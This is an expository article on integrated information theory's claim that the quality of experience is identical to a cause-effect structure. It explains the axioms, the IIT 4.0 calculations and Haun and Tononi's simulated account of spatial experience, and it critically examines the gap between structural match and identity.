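# Integrated information theory's identity between cause-effect structure and the quality of experience

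## What IIT claims about the quality of experience

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects, which a physical system, such as part of a brain, specifies by its current state. "Experience" here means anything that feels like something to undergo, such as seeing a blue sky, hearing the ocean or dreaming of a friend's face. Tononi and his collaborators have revised the theory several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) presents the current version.

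### Presence and quality

The theory aims to explain why there is an experience at all and why a particular experience feels the way it does. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) states these as two separate questions.

It is also hard to explain why consciousness is present in some cases and absent in others. People lose consciousness in dreamless sleep although the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, stays active. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, but widespread damage to it does not directly affect consciousness.

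Phenomenal quality is how an experience feels to its subject, as opposed to whether there is an experience or how much of it there is. Questions about quality include why the sky feels spread out, why a tune feels as though it flows, and why red looks the way it does and not the way green does. Philosophers usually raise such questions about colours and pains. Grasso and his co-authors treat space and time as qualities too, rather than as a neutral background against which colours appear.

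The issue here is what determines phenomenal quality. Whether a system is conscious matters only where IIT makes quality depend on it. Quality clearly does depend on it in one way, because under IIT a system that is not conscious lacks the kind of structure that an experience is, and so has no phenomenal quality to explain.

### The axioms and their causal counterparts

Tononi and his colleagues start from experience. They list the features that no conceivable experience could lack, which they call axioms, and then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They call the matching physical requirements postulates. Much other research on consciousness starts from the brain and asks how experience could arise from it.

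One tests an axiom by trying to imagine an exception. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) apply this test to the unity of experience, using a flash and a bang. Trying to imagine the two as independent parts of one experience results in either a single "flashbang", which is a whole, or two separate experiences, each of which is a whole.

IIT's proponents call many familiar features of experience accidental, meaning that some experiences have them and others don't. People can conceive of an experience without space, the passage of time, a sense of self or any emotion, and dreams, drugs and meditation sometimes produce such experiences. Extendedness, flow and colour count as accidental, so no axiom covers them. If the theory is right, the details of the cause-effect structure must account for these qualities.

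IIT uses "physical" in an unusual sense, to mean having cause-effect power, which is the ability both to be affected by something and to affect something in turn. An experimenter tests for it by setting units to various states and seeing what follows. Nothing else about the units counts, not even mass or charge. A full table of which states lead to which others, and with what probability, would be a complete physical description. An earlier version of the idea appears in Plato's *Sophist*, where a speaker proposes that whatever can affect something or be affected is real. Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024), in *Glossary of IIT Terms*, note that IIT's version is stricter because it requires both powers, while Plato's speaker asks for either.

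A substrate is a set of interacting units, such as neurons or logic gates, that has a current state and that someone could observe and manipulate. Each axiom has a corresponding postulate. Proponents call existence the "zeroth" axiom because the other five presuppose it.

| Axiom | What is true of every experience | What its substrate must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists: there is something. | Its units take and make a difference. |
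| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself. | It takes and makes a difference within itself. |
| Information | It is specific: this experience and no other. | In its current state it selects one particular cause state and one particular effect state. |
| Integration | It is one whole and does not come apart into separate experiences. | It selects them as a whole set of units, irreducible to separate subsets. |
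| Exclusion | It is definite: it contains all that it contains, neither less nor more. | It does so as one definite set of units, neither fewer nor more. |
| Composition | It has a structure of distinctions and of relations that bind them. | Its subsets have causes and effects over other subsets, and these can overlap. |

Albantakis and her co-authors illustrate the middle column with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and a body. The scene exists for that person. The wall looks white and not some other way. The left and right sides of the room appear together in one experience. The scene includes more than its left half but not the wall behind the person's head. Its parts are also related to each other, with the body lying on the bed and the bed standing in the room.

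Proponents regard the axioms in the middle column as irrefutable, but they offer the postulates in the right-hand column as good explanations of the axioms, and Tononi and Boly grant that one can deny a postulate without absurdity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of an epiphenomenalist, who believes that conscious states exist and have causes but have no effects of their own. An epiphenomenalist accepts that experience exists but rejects the claim that whatever exists must make a difference. Moving from the axioms to the postulates requires treating existence as causal power, and everything IIT says about quality depends on that assumption.

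### From a substrate to a Φ-structure

The postulates up to exclusion pick out a set of units. Composition then describes what that set specifies.

IIT selects among overlapping sets of units by comparing their integrated information, written φ (phi), which measures how much difference it would make to cut a set at its weakest point. A value of zero means that the set is reducible to its parts. A set whose φ exceeds that of every set overlapping with it is a complex, and in IIT only a complex can be a substrate of consciousness. Tononi and Boly use a toy case with three units, A, B and C, of which A is off and the others are on. A and B together form the complex, and C is treated as a fixed background condition outside it. Proponents expect the main complex in the human brain to lie mostly in the rear and central parts of the cortex, but this prediction remains controversial.

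The next step, composition, is to find the cause and effect that each subset of the complex specifies, in its current state, within the complex. In the toy case, the subsets are A alone, B alone, and A and B together. If a subset's cause and effect are irreducible and fit the cause and effect that the complex specifies as a whole, the subset and its cause and effect together form a causal distinction. An irreducible overlap among the causes and effects of distinctions is a causal relation. All the distinctions and relations of a substrate form its cause-effect structure, which is called a Φ-structure when the substrate is a complex.

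Proponents call working out this structure "unfolding". Tononi and Boly compare it to pitching a tent that came packed in a bag, or expanding a compressed file. Unfolding a system of two units takes little work, but doing so for anything like a brain is far from feasible because the number of possible relations grows extremely fast as units are added.

In IIT, a content of experience, such as a face or a patch of blue, corresponds to a sub-structure of the cause-effect structure. Two contents are alike to the degree that their sub-structures are alike. The φ values of all the distinctions and relations add up to Φ, which stands for how much consciousness there is. The quality of the experience lies in how the structure is put together, not in Φ itself.

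### The explanatory identity

Albantakis and colleagues state IIT's claim about quality as "an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure unfolded from a maximal substrate", where a maximal substrate is a complex. On this view, every property of the experience, essential or accidental, is fully accounted for by some property of the Φ-structure that the complex specifies in its current state. Proponents call this the explanatory identity, and Tononi and Boly summarize it as "quality is structure".

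The physical side of this identity is the cause-effect structure, not the neurons, their wiring or their activity. For Tononi and Boly, what genuinely exists is the substrate unfolded into this structure, and the bare substrate is only a convenient summary, something to probe and tabulate. Wiring and activity matter only because together they determine which causal powers the units have at a given moment, and so determine the structure.

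This has some odd consequences. A change in the connections among neurons could change an experience even if every neuron kept firing exactly as before. Neurons that stay silent, but could have fired, contribute to how things feel. Plenty of brain activity, however, should make no difference to experience. Suppose that the units of the complex are minicolumns, narrow columns of cortical cells, and that each updates its state about every 30 milliseconds. A shift in the timing of one neuron's impulses might then have measurable effects elsewhere in the brain, but the experience would stay the same as long as the shift did not alter any minicolumn's state.

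IIT identifies the quality of an experience with a cause-effect structure, not with anything the brain does. Tononi and Boly put this in two slogans. The first, "being is not happening", means that an experience is a structure present at a moment, not a process that takes time. They apply this even to the experience of time passing. The second, "being is not doing", is directed against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other mental states.

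The theory describes this identity in two ways that seem to conflict. Albantakis and her co-authors require a one-to-one correspondence between how an experience feels and how the distinctions and relations are arranged, which sounds like a match between two items, but in the same passage they deny that they mean a correspondence between two separate things. The glossary by Grasso and colleagues adds that the identity is not meant to reduce experience to "nothing but" a Φ-structure either. Experience comes first, and an observer can account for it in terms of cause-effect power. This is a little unusual, because identity normally runs both ways: if water is H₂O, then H₂O is water. The qualifier "explanatory" gives the claim a direction, from a physical description to the experience it explains.

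According to an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article based on an earlier version of IIT, Tononi could have claimed only that certain physical features are necessary for consciousness, sufficient for it, or the best way of realizing it. The article suggests that he may have chosen identity for its simplicity, since it leaves one thing to account for instead of two that always go together. But evidence that the physical features and consciousness go together would support the more cautious theory equally well, so the identity needs a separate argument.

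Grasso and colleagues describe the identity as a conjecture and derive a test from it. Altering the cause-effect structure while keeping activity and behaviour comparable should also alter the content of experience. They say that failure to find such a change would count against IIT.

### Same form and same thing

Suppose a subway line has five stations, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, and a diagram on the carriage wall shows them as five dots in a row. If each dot is paired with its station, two dots are neighbours on the diagram exactly when their stations are neighbours on the line. A one-to-one mapping like this, which preserves all the relations in a structure, is an isomorphism. The relations have to be specified, because the diagram preserves which stations are neighbours but not how many metres lie between them or how deep the platforms are.

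Flipping the row of dots end to end swaps Ash with Elm and Birch with Dogwood, and leaves Cedar in place. All neighbours remain neighbours, so the flip is an automorphism, a mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations. If someone rubbed the names off the diagram, a visitor who knew only which dots were neighbours would have two equally good ways to match dots to stations. If trains ran only from Ash towards Elm and the diagram showed this with an arrow, the flip would reverse the arrow and break a relation, leaving only one possible matching.

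But even a unique matching does not make two things identical. A subway map may match only one subway, but it is still a separate object, made of ink rather than tunnels, and people cannot ride it to work.

Suppose researchers had shown, for some experience, that every distinction and relation within it has exactly one counterpart in a causal structure. A sceptic could accept this and still ask whether the experience and the structure are one thing or, if they are not, whether the structure settles how the experience feels. The step from two things having the same form to their being one thing, or to one fixing how the other feels, needs an argument. This step is called the "isomorphism gap" here, though the term is not established. The gap is narrower than the better-known "explanatory gap" between brain and experience because it remains even for someone who grants a perfect structural match.

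*Structure & Quality* (2025) defines structure as whatever an abstract description, such as an equation, can capture completely, and quality as the intrinsic, ineffable character that people meet in their own experience. The paper adds that qualities must have some structure too, since otherwise a mapping would have nothing to preserve. Its companion, *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), starts from the assumption that nobody can derive qualities from structure alone, so a theory can at most describe which qualities go with which structures. This assumption states the gap clearly, but an IIT proponent would reject it.

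In the old puzzle of the "inverted spectrum", two people's colour experiences stand in all the same relations to one another, but one person has on seeing red the experience that the other has on seeing green. If the structure of colour experience had an automorphism that swapped red and green, its form would allow an inverted spectrum, just as the unlabelled diagram allows two matchings. Tononi and Boly rule out the inverted spectrum because it is incompatible with the identity of quality and structure. They are right about the incompatibility, but their conclusion follows from the identity and so cannot be used as evidence for it.

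IIT makes two claims, and the gap can arise at either. The first is that an experience is nothing more than a structure of distinctions and relations. The second is that this phenomenal structure is identical to the Φ-structure. Introspection gives the first claim some support in the case of space, because people can attend to regions of the visual field and notice how they overlap and contain one another. Grasso and his co-authors concede that nobody can take the redness of red apart this way, so introspection doesn't support the claim for red. They infer that red has a hidden structure from the success they expect with space, time and objects, which makes the claim about colour an extrapolation.

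Other theorists give different answers about what fixes quality. *Function and Phenomenology* also proposes an identity, but with functions that carry information and control behaviour, and argues that this explains why experience and neural organization share a form. Neurophenomenal structuralism, the subject of *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024), posits a mapping between neural and phenomenal structures. Fleming and Shea (2024) discuss the quality-space hypothesis, on which similarity relations make up part of what an experience is like. The theories differ partly on whether causal powers, functions or similarities matter, and partly on whether sharing a structure amounts to identity.

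## How a cause-effect structure is computed from a network

IIT identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure. Anyone with a full description of a very small network and its current state can calculate this structure. Albantakis and colleagues give the current procedure, IIT 4.0, in the 2023 version of their paper. The first half of the procedure finds the complex, and the second half unfolds it into distinctions and relations.

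### The transition probability matrix

The calculation starts from a transition probability matrix, a table giving the probability of each next state of the network from each present state:

$$\mathcal{T}_U \equiv p(\bar{u} \mid u)$$

Here $U$ is the set of all units, $u$ is its present state and $\bar{u}$ is a possible next state. If each unit is either on or off, $n$ units have $2^n$ joint states, so the table for eight units has 256 rows and 256 columns.

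The probabilities describe interventions, in which one sets the network to state $u$, even if it would never reach that state by itself, and records what follows. Just watching the network run could mislead, since two neurons may fire together only because a third drives both. The theory also assumes that units do not influence each other within a single time step, so the probability of a joint next state is the product of the probabilities for the separate units.

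### Finding the complex

For a candidate set of units $S$ in its current state $s$, the calculation treats the units outside the set as background conditions. To compute effects, it holds these background units in their current states. To compute causes, it weights their possible earlier states by how well each would explain the current state of the whole network.

The next step is to find which effect the set specifies. Each possible next state $\bar{s}$ gets a value for its intrinsic information:

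$$ii_e(s,\bar{s}) = p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p_e(\bar{s})}$$

The term $p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)$ is the probability of that next state given the current one, and $p_e(\bar{s})$ is its average probability over all the states the set could have been in. The logarithm, called "informativeness", measures how far the current state raises the probability above chance. The factor in front, called "selectivity", measures how concentrated the probability is on this state. Their product is measured in ibits, short for intrinsic bits.

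For example, a unit that always keeps its own state has one certain next state, which would have probability 0.5 by chance, so it specifies 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. If a second unit that switches on and off at random is added, the pair can end up in either of two states, each with probability 0.5 against a chance level of 0.25, which gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. An ordinary measure of information would still give one bit, whereas IIT's measure falls when a noisy unit is added.

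The set's effect is the next state with the highest value. Its cause is the earlier state with the highest value of a similar quantity:

$$ii_c(s,\bar{s}) = p_c^{\leftarrow}(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid\bar{s})}{p_c(s)}$$

The arrow marks a backward probability, the probability that $\bar{s}$ came before $s$. Bayes' rule gives this probability, using a uniform prior over earlier states. The cause in this sense need not be the state the network was actually in a moment ago.

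Integration comes next. One divides the set into parts and replaces some of the connections between them with random noise. Let $\theta$ be a way of cutting the set, and let $q$ be $p_e(s'_e\mid s)$, the probability of the effect state $s'_e$ already found. If $q_\theta$ is the probability of that same state after the cut, the loss on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e(s,\theta)=q\,\max\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{q}{q_\theta}\right)$$

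so a cut that raises the probability counts as no loss. A matching formula gives $\varphi_c$ for the cause. The smaller of the two is the system integrated information for that cut, $\varphi_s$. A cut may sever only the inputs or only the outputs of a part, so parts with one-way connections between them do not make an integrated system.

The set's $\varphi_s$ is the loss from its minimum partition, which is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss possible for a cut of that shape. This largest possible loss equals the number of unit-to-unit connections that the cut could sever. Without dividing by it, cutting off a single unit would often look like the weakest cut because it severs so few connections. The division is used only to choose the cut, and $\varphi_s$ itself is the undivided loss.

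Among overlapping sets of units, the one with the highest $\varphi_s$ is the complex. In the toy case of three units, A and B together have a $\varphi_s$ of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04, so A and B form the complex. Albantakis and colleagues also describe a six-unit network with a $\varphi_s$ of 0.15, in which a set of four units has 0.27. Those four form a complex and the full network does not, although an outside observer would see it behave as an integrated whole. One then sets the four aside and searches the remaining units for further complexes. In principle, the search should also cover every grain, from molecules to brain regions, which raises further problems.

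### Finding the distinctions

Every subset of the complex, from single units up to the whole, is a candidate mechanism. A mechanism's purview is the subset of units over which it has a cause or an effect, and every subset is also a candidate purview.

To isolate what a mechanism $M$ in state $m$ does by itself, the calculation averages over all possible states of the complex's other units. When calculating effects, it holds units outside the complex in their current states. The averaging gives a probability for each unit of the purview $Z$, and their product is $\pi_e(z\mid m)$, the probability of the purview state $z$.

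1. For a given purview, find the state $z'_e$ with the highest intrinsic information. The formula is the same as for the system, with $\pi_e(z;M)$, the average over all states of the mechanism, as the chance level:

$$ii_e(m,z)=\pi_e(z\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_e(z\mid m)}{\pi_e(z;M)}$$

2. Cut the mechanism and its purview apart in every permitted way, and find the loss at the minimum partition. The formula again has the same form as for the system, with $q$ now standing for $\pi_e(z'_e\mid m)$:

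$$\varphi_e(m,Z,\theta)=q\,\max\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{q}{q_\theta}\right)$$

3. Do this for all purviews and keep the one with the highest $\varphi_e$.

The same search on the cause side gives $\varphi_c$. The value of the distinction is the smaller of the two:

$$\varphi_d=\min(\varphi_c,\varphi_e)$$

If a mechanism's integrated information is zero, the mechanism is reducible and contributes no distinction. A distinction must also be consistent with the cause and effect that the whole complex specifies. For example, if the complex specifies that a certain unit will be off, a mechanism whose effect includes that unit being on contributes no distinction.

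The procedure alternates between taking the largest value and the smallest, which IIT justifies with two principles. The first is that "what exists is what exists the most", so the procedure selects the state, the purview and the set of units with the largest values. The second is that nothing exists more than the least it exists, so the weakest cut and the weaker of cause and effect determine the value. It is fairly intuitive that a whole is only as unified as its weakest point, but less obvious why a set of units with slightly less integrated information than a competing set should not exist at all. Albantakis and colleagues offer both principles as good explanations and do not claim to prove them.

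### Two units in a line of eight

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, worked through a small example. They simulated eight units in a line, A to H. Each unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and of strength ¼ to each neighbour. To find out what a unit does next, one adds up the strengths of its connections from units that are on. If the total is $x$, the unit will be on at the next step with probability

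$$\frac{x^5}{\tfrac14+x^5}$$

A unit that is off and has no active neighbours will certainly stay off. One active neighbour gives it a 0.4% chance of switching on, and two give it an 11% chance.

Suppose all eight units are off, and take C and D together as the mechanism. The simplest purview is C alone. Since C and D are off, the only other unit that could affect C is its neighbour B. B is not in the mechanism, so the calculation gives it equal odds of being on or off, and C stays off with probability 0.998. There are three ways to cut the mechanism from this purview. Haun and Tononi give the value for the first, and the other two can be calculated from their parameters.

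| Connection replaced with noise | Probability that C stays off | Difference made |
|---|---|---|
| D to C | 0.970 | 0.041 |
| C to itself | 0.568 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.533 | 0.90 |

Cutting D from C makes the least difference, so the integrated information over C is 0.998 × log₂(0.998/0.970) = 0.041. This value is small because D adds little to the effect C has on itself.

A larger purview, C and D together, gives a higher value. The probability that both units stay off is 0.9961. The weakest cut severs the connections between C and D in both directions and leaves each unit's connection to itself, which lowers the probability to 0.9414. This gives 0.9961 × log₂(0.9961/0.9414) = 0.081, about twice the previous value.

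Adding E to the purview lowers the value again, because E's next state depends mostly on its present one and the mechanism includes E's neighbour D but not E. The probability that all three units will be off is only 0.57, and separating C from D and E gives a value of at most 0.046. Haun and Tononi found that no purview has a higher value than C and D, so the mechanism's effect is that C and D are both off. Its best cause is also that C and D were both off, with a φ of 0.052. The distinction's φ is the smaller of the cause and effect values, which is 0.052.

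That number belongs to the 2019 version of the measure. Haun and Tononi compared the probabilities of all purview states before and after a cut and picked the state with the largest difference, whether the cut had raised or lowered its probability. IIT 4.0 first picks the state using the intact mechanism, then counts the difference only if the cut lowers that state's probability. On the cause side, the 2019 measure compares probabilities of the earlier state given the present one, while the logarithm in IIT 4.0 uses the probability of the present state given the earlier one.

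The change affects this example. Under the 2019 measure, the cut between C and D raises the backward probability of the cause from 0.791 to 0.828. This gives −0.052, and the measure takes the absolute value, 0.052. For the same cause and cut, the IIT 4.0 formula gives 0.791 × log₂(0.9961/0.9414), or about 0.064. IIT 4.0 therefore does not assign 0.052 to this mechanism, and finding the value it does assign would also require a new search for the best purview. Haun and Tononi also did not test whether the eight units form a complex, because they were interested in the quality of experience, not its quantity.

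### Relations and the finished structure

Two or more distinctions stand in a relation if their causes or effects share at least one unit in the same state. If one mechanism specifies that D is off and another specifies that D is on, they do not overlap at D. Each distinction can take part through its cause, its effect or both, so a pair of distinctions can overlap in up to nine ways, which are called the "faces" of a single relation.

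The integrated information of a relation among a set of distinctions $\mathbf{d}$ is

$$\varphi_r(\mathbf{d})=\min_{d\in\mathbf{d}}\;|o|\,\frac{\varphi_d}{|z_c^*(d)\cup z_e^*(d)|}$$

$|o|$ is the number of units in the overlap, counting all its faces, and the denominator is the number of different units in the cause and effect of distinction $d$. A unit that is on in the cause and off in the effect counts twice. The formula divides the φ of each distinction evenly among its units, adds up the shares in the overlap, and takes the smallest of these sums. Suppose one distinction covers B, C and D with a φ of 0.06, and another covers C, D and E with a φ of 0.09. They overlap at C and D. The first contributes 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and the second 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so the relation has a φ of 0.04.

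According to Haun and Tononi, relations also establish which unit in one purview is the same as a unit in another, which distinctions alone cannot do. They are needed because the labels an outside observer gives the units, such as A, B and C, do not exist within the system. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, mechanisms that specify effects on each unit singly and on all three together give three relations, and the units have no order. Adding effects on A and B together and on B and C together raises the number of relations to 17 and places B between A and C.

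With $D$ for the set of distinctions and $R(D)$ for the set of relations among them, the finished structure and its Φ are

$$C(D)=D\cup R(D),\qquad \Phi=\sum_{C(D)}\varphi$$

$\varphi_s$ determines which units form a complex, and Φ measures how much structure that complex specifies. Albantakis and colleagues calculated both for six units in a ring, each copying the one before it. The ring is a complex with a $\varphi_s$ of 1.74 ibits, but only its single units specify distinctions, and its Φ is just 7.65. Six units with more varied connections specify 27 distinctions and over 1.5 million relations, with a Φ of 11,452.

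### Why the structure is so much larger than the wiring diagram

A wiring diagram has one item for each unit and one for each connection, but a cause-effect structure can have a distinction for every subset of units and a relation for every subset of distinctions. Its maximum size therefore grows doubly exponentially with the number of units.

| Units | Connections, at most | Distinctions, at most | Relations, at most |
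|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 6 | 36 | 63 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 | 64 | 255 | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ |

Most networks stay far below these limits because many subsets are reducible and many distinctions do not overlap. Still, the contrast is central to IIT's account of quality. IIT's proponents argue that a rich visual experience should be compared with the causal powers of a grid of neurons, including those of all its combinations of units, and not with the grid itself, which may seem far too simple to match the experience.

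Almost any densely connected network will produce a great many irreducible subsets and overlaps, and the theory counts all of them, so a large structure is not by itself evidence that the theory is right. To support the identity, the structure would need to have the right form as well as enough parts.

Albantakis and colleagues prove that one can calculate the sum of the relations' φ values without listing the relations, which makes their number less of an obstacle. For each unit, one sorts the distinctions that include it by their φ per unit. The distinction with the lowest φ per unit in a group sets the value for the whole group, so one only needs to count the groups in which each distinction is the lowest. But one must first find the distinctions, which for eight units means testing 255 mechanisms against 255 purviews for both causes and effects. That is about 130,000 combinations, each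 with many possible cuts.

### Inactive and inactivated units

An inactive unit is off but could have been on, whereas an inactivated unit cannot be on, for instance because a drug has blocked it. The two may look the same in a recording of activity, but they give the network different transition probability matrices and therefore different cause-effect structures.

In the line of eight units, D being off makes a difference to C only because D could have been on. It raises the probability that C stays off from 0.970, the figure when D is on half the time, to 0.998. If D were stuck off, there would be no other state to average over, so the probability would be 0.998 with or without the cut, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would be zero.

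Albantakis and colleagues tested the effect on a whole structure with a network of five units, A to E, of which A, B and E were on.

| State of unit E | Units in the complex | Distinctions | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 5 | 23 | 22.26 |
| Inactive | 5 | 23 | somewhat lower |
| Inactivated | 4 | 14 | 3.35 |

Switching E off changed several causes and effects and removed some relations, but left the number of distinctions the same. Inactivating E removed it and every distinction that depended on it from the complex. If the identity holds, a silent but working patch of cortex contributes to an experience, perhaps one of empty space, while a blocked patch contributes nothing. These results come from a simulation, so they show what IIT implies rather than what happens in a brain.

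### How the calculation has changed

Tononi and his collaborators still aim to describe the quality of an experience as a structure, but have changed the structure several times. In 2009 David Balduzzi and Tononi described an experience as a shape in "qualia space", which has one axis for each possible state of the system. Each point in this space is a set of probabilities for those states, and arrows between points make up the shape.

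Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented IIT 3.0, in which an experience is a "conceptual structure". Its "concepts" were the forerunners of today's distinctions. IIT 3.0 had no explicit relations between concepts. Similarities among concepts entered only through the theory's distance measure, which depended on how much probability had to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Haun and Tononi added explicit relations in 2019 and dropped the word "concept", which suggested thinking rather than perceiving. IIT 4.0 revised the measures for both distinctions and relations. It also redefined Φ as a sum over the whole structure, whereas in IIT 3.0 Φ covered only the parts that the weakest cut affected.

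These changes matter for the identity because, if an experience is identical to a particular structure, at most one of these versions can be exactly right. A match between experience and structure under one version may not hold under the next. Albantakis and colleagues argue that the basic measure in IIT 4.0 is no longer a matter of choice, because it is the only one that meets three requirements they draw from the postulates. But this uniqueness applies only to how two sets of probabilities are compared, not to every step that uses the comparison. They list the treatment of background conditions and ties as still open.

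Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revised the measure again in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a fully deterministic system has no real alternatives from its own point of view, and so cannot make a difference to itself. They add a quantity that measures the available alternatives, $-\log_2 p_e(s'_e\mid s)$, and a counterpart for causes, and $\varphi_s$ can no longer exceed either. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability $p$, $\varphi_s$ now peaks at 0.427 when $p=0.744$ and falls to zero when $p=1$.

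Under the new rule, the line of eight units would contain no complex at the level of these units when they are all off. Each unit is then certain to stay off, so $\varphi_s$ is zero for the whole line and for every part of it. The structure that Haun and Tononi unfolded from the line therefore could not be an experience. If noise gave each unit a 1% chance of switching on by itself, $\varphi_s$ for the whole line could still be no higher than about 0.12. Mayner and colleagues expect groups of neurons to be more variable than idealized units like these.

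## The account of spatial experience

The line of eight units comes from Haun and Tononi's *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, an attempt to use a cause-effect structure to explain why space feels extended. Someone looking at the night sky, for example, sees a dark expanse with points of light in it, and the expanse feels extended whatever its colour.

"Space" here means the spatial side of experience itself, which is there even in a dream, not the physical space outside the head or the mental model an animal uses to find its way around. Few people had asked why it feels as it does. The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze argued that the location of a point is just as qualitative as its colour. William James thought extendedness was a primitive feeling, like pain, which would mean it has no parts to analyse. Haun and Tononi think it does have parts, and that anyone can find them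 by paying attention.

They start with space mainly because it is open to introspection in a way that colour is not. Space is also part of most experience, since an itch has a place on the body much as a star has a place in the sky. It is also obvious where to look for the substrate. In many areas towards the back of the cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field or the skin, and in some of these areas neighbouring cells are also strongly connected to each other. Such a network is called a grid.

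### Spots and their relations

A spot is any region a person can pick out in the field of view. It can be as large as the whole sky or as small as a single star, and it can be empty. Haun and Tononi write that "the blot is on a spot", meaning that a bright blot on a blank canvas appears at a place that was already there.

A mere collection of spots would not feel like space. The spots also have to stand in certain relations:

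- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Inclusion: every spot includes smaller spots and lies within larger ones. If one spot includes a second and the second includes a third, the first includes the third.
- Connection: for any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the overlap is itself a spot.
- Fusion: for any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the two together make up a further spot.

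Connection and fusion also hold in reverse, so any spot is the overlap of two larger spots and the union of two smaller ones. The exceptions are the whole field, because nothing is larger, and the smallest points, because they have no parts.

Grasso and colleagues describe how space would feel without each relation. A spot that included no others would feel like a point, and one that lay within no others would feel like the whole field. Without connection, neighbouring spots would seem unrelated and at no definite distance from each other. Without fusion, space would feel fragmented.

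Reflexivity sounds trivial by comparison, since it is hard to imagine a spot that does not overlap itself. Grasso and his co-authors think it captures the static character of space, in which "here" stays here, whereas a moment in time seems to point away from itself. The condition is harder to meet on the causal side, because a mechanism can easily have its cause over some units and its effect over others.

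The other familiar properties of space follow from these relations. In a simplified field of view with only eight places in a row, A to H, every unbroken run of places, such as CDE, is a spot.

The region of the spot CDE is the set of spots it includes: CD, DE, C, D and E. Its location is the set of eleven spots that include it, from BCDE and CDEF up to the whole row, much as a postal address locates a house by naming the street, town and country that contain it. Its size is the number of spots in its region. Its boundary consists of the smallest spots connected to it, BC and EF, which straddle its two ends. The distance between two spots is the smallest spot to which both extend. This is CDEF for CDE and DEF, and CDEFGH for CDE and GH, so GH is further from CDE than DEF is.

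By this definition, ABCD has a boundary only on its right, at DE, because no spot straddles its left end. The whole row has no boundary at all. Similarly, people cannot see beyond their visual field, but they don't see an edge around it either. Haun and Tononi leave open how far their definition of distance meets mathematical requirements, such as the rule that the distance from a thing to itself must be zero.

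### Finding the relations in the simulated line

None of this is about causes. The simulation tests whether a simple grid, here the line of eight units, all off, specifies a structure with the same relations.

Of the 255 possible mechanisms, 133 specify a distinction and the other 122 are reducible. The irreducible ones range from single units, through pairs and triplets of adjacent or nearly adjacent units, to all eight units together. Haun and Tononi count 7,976 second-order relations, which hold between two distinctions, and more than 870,000 third-order relations, which hold among three. Because 133 distinctions form only 383,306 trios, the third-order count must include several overlaps for some trios, each between a different combination of causes and effects. IIT 4.0 would treat a trio's overlaps as faces of a single relation.

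The table below sets out the proposed match. "CDE" now stands for the distinction whose mechanism is units C, D and E.

| In experience | In the cause-effect structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | A distinction | CDE |
| Reflexivity | The distinction's cause and effect overlap | CDE has both its cause and its effect over C, D and E |
| Inclusion | The cause and effect of one distinction cover all the units of another's | CDE includes DE |
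| Connection | Two distinctions partly overlap, and a third covers just the overlap | CDE and DEF connect over DE |
| Fusion | A third distinction covers both and nothing else | CDE and DEF fuse into CDEF |
| Region | The distinctions it includes | For CDE, these include CD and DE |
| Location | The distinctions that include it | For CDE, these include CDEF and CDEFG |
| Size | The number of distinctions in its region | CDE is larger than DE |
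| Boundary | The smallest distinctions connected to it | For CDE, BC and EF |
| Distance | The smallest distinction to which both extend | For CDE and DEF, CDEF |

Together, these many relations also establish the order of the units in a row. For example, CDE overlaps DEF at two units but EFG at only one.

The match is good but not perfect. Cause and effect cover exactly the same units in 115 of the 133 distinctions, differ by one unit in 16, and differ by two units in the other 2. A total of 117 distinctions are extended in at least one direction. Of these, 81 extend both up to larger distinctions and down to smaller ones, and 36 extend in only one direction. The remaining 16 distinctions cover single units and do not connect to anything.

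Nearly every spot is supposed to have this property, but only 81 out of 133 do. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the small size of the grid. In an ideal row of eight places, where the spots are the 36 unbroken runs, only 20 runs are both a fusion of smaller runs and able to fuse into a larger one, compared with 4,850 out of 5,050 in an ideal row of 100 places.

Haun and Tononi also tested a scrambled network with the same number of units and connections as the grid. It specified 153 distinctions, 20 more than the grid, and none were extended. Only one connected both up and down, none fused both up and down, and 18 had no overlap between their own cause and effect. Other scrambled networks gave similar results. This is the most persuasive part of the simulation, because it shows that not every large cause-effect structure has these spatial relations. The comparison is slightly imperfect,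 though, because scrambling also made some connections negative, so that they discouraged a unit from switching on, and the grid had no negative connections.

### Structures too poor to feel spatial

If a substrate specified distinctions only over its single units, nothing would join these points into a bigger spot, so they could not feel extended. Such a substrate would not even be integrated. If it specified only one distinction, over all its units together, the result would at most be an undifferentiated "lump", with no parts to spread out. Haun and Tononi argue that having both the points and the whole would not be enough either. Each point would lie within the whole, but nothing would place one point nearer to a second than to a third. The feeling of space depends on the many distinctions of intermediate size, such as CD, CDE and CDEF.

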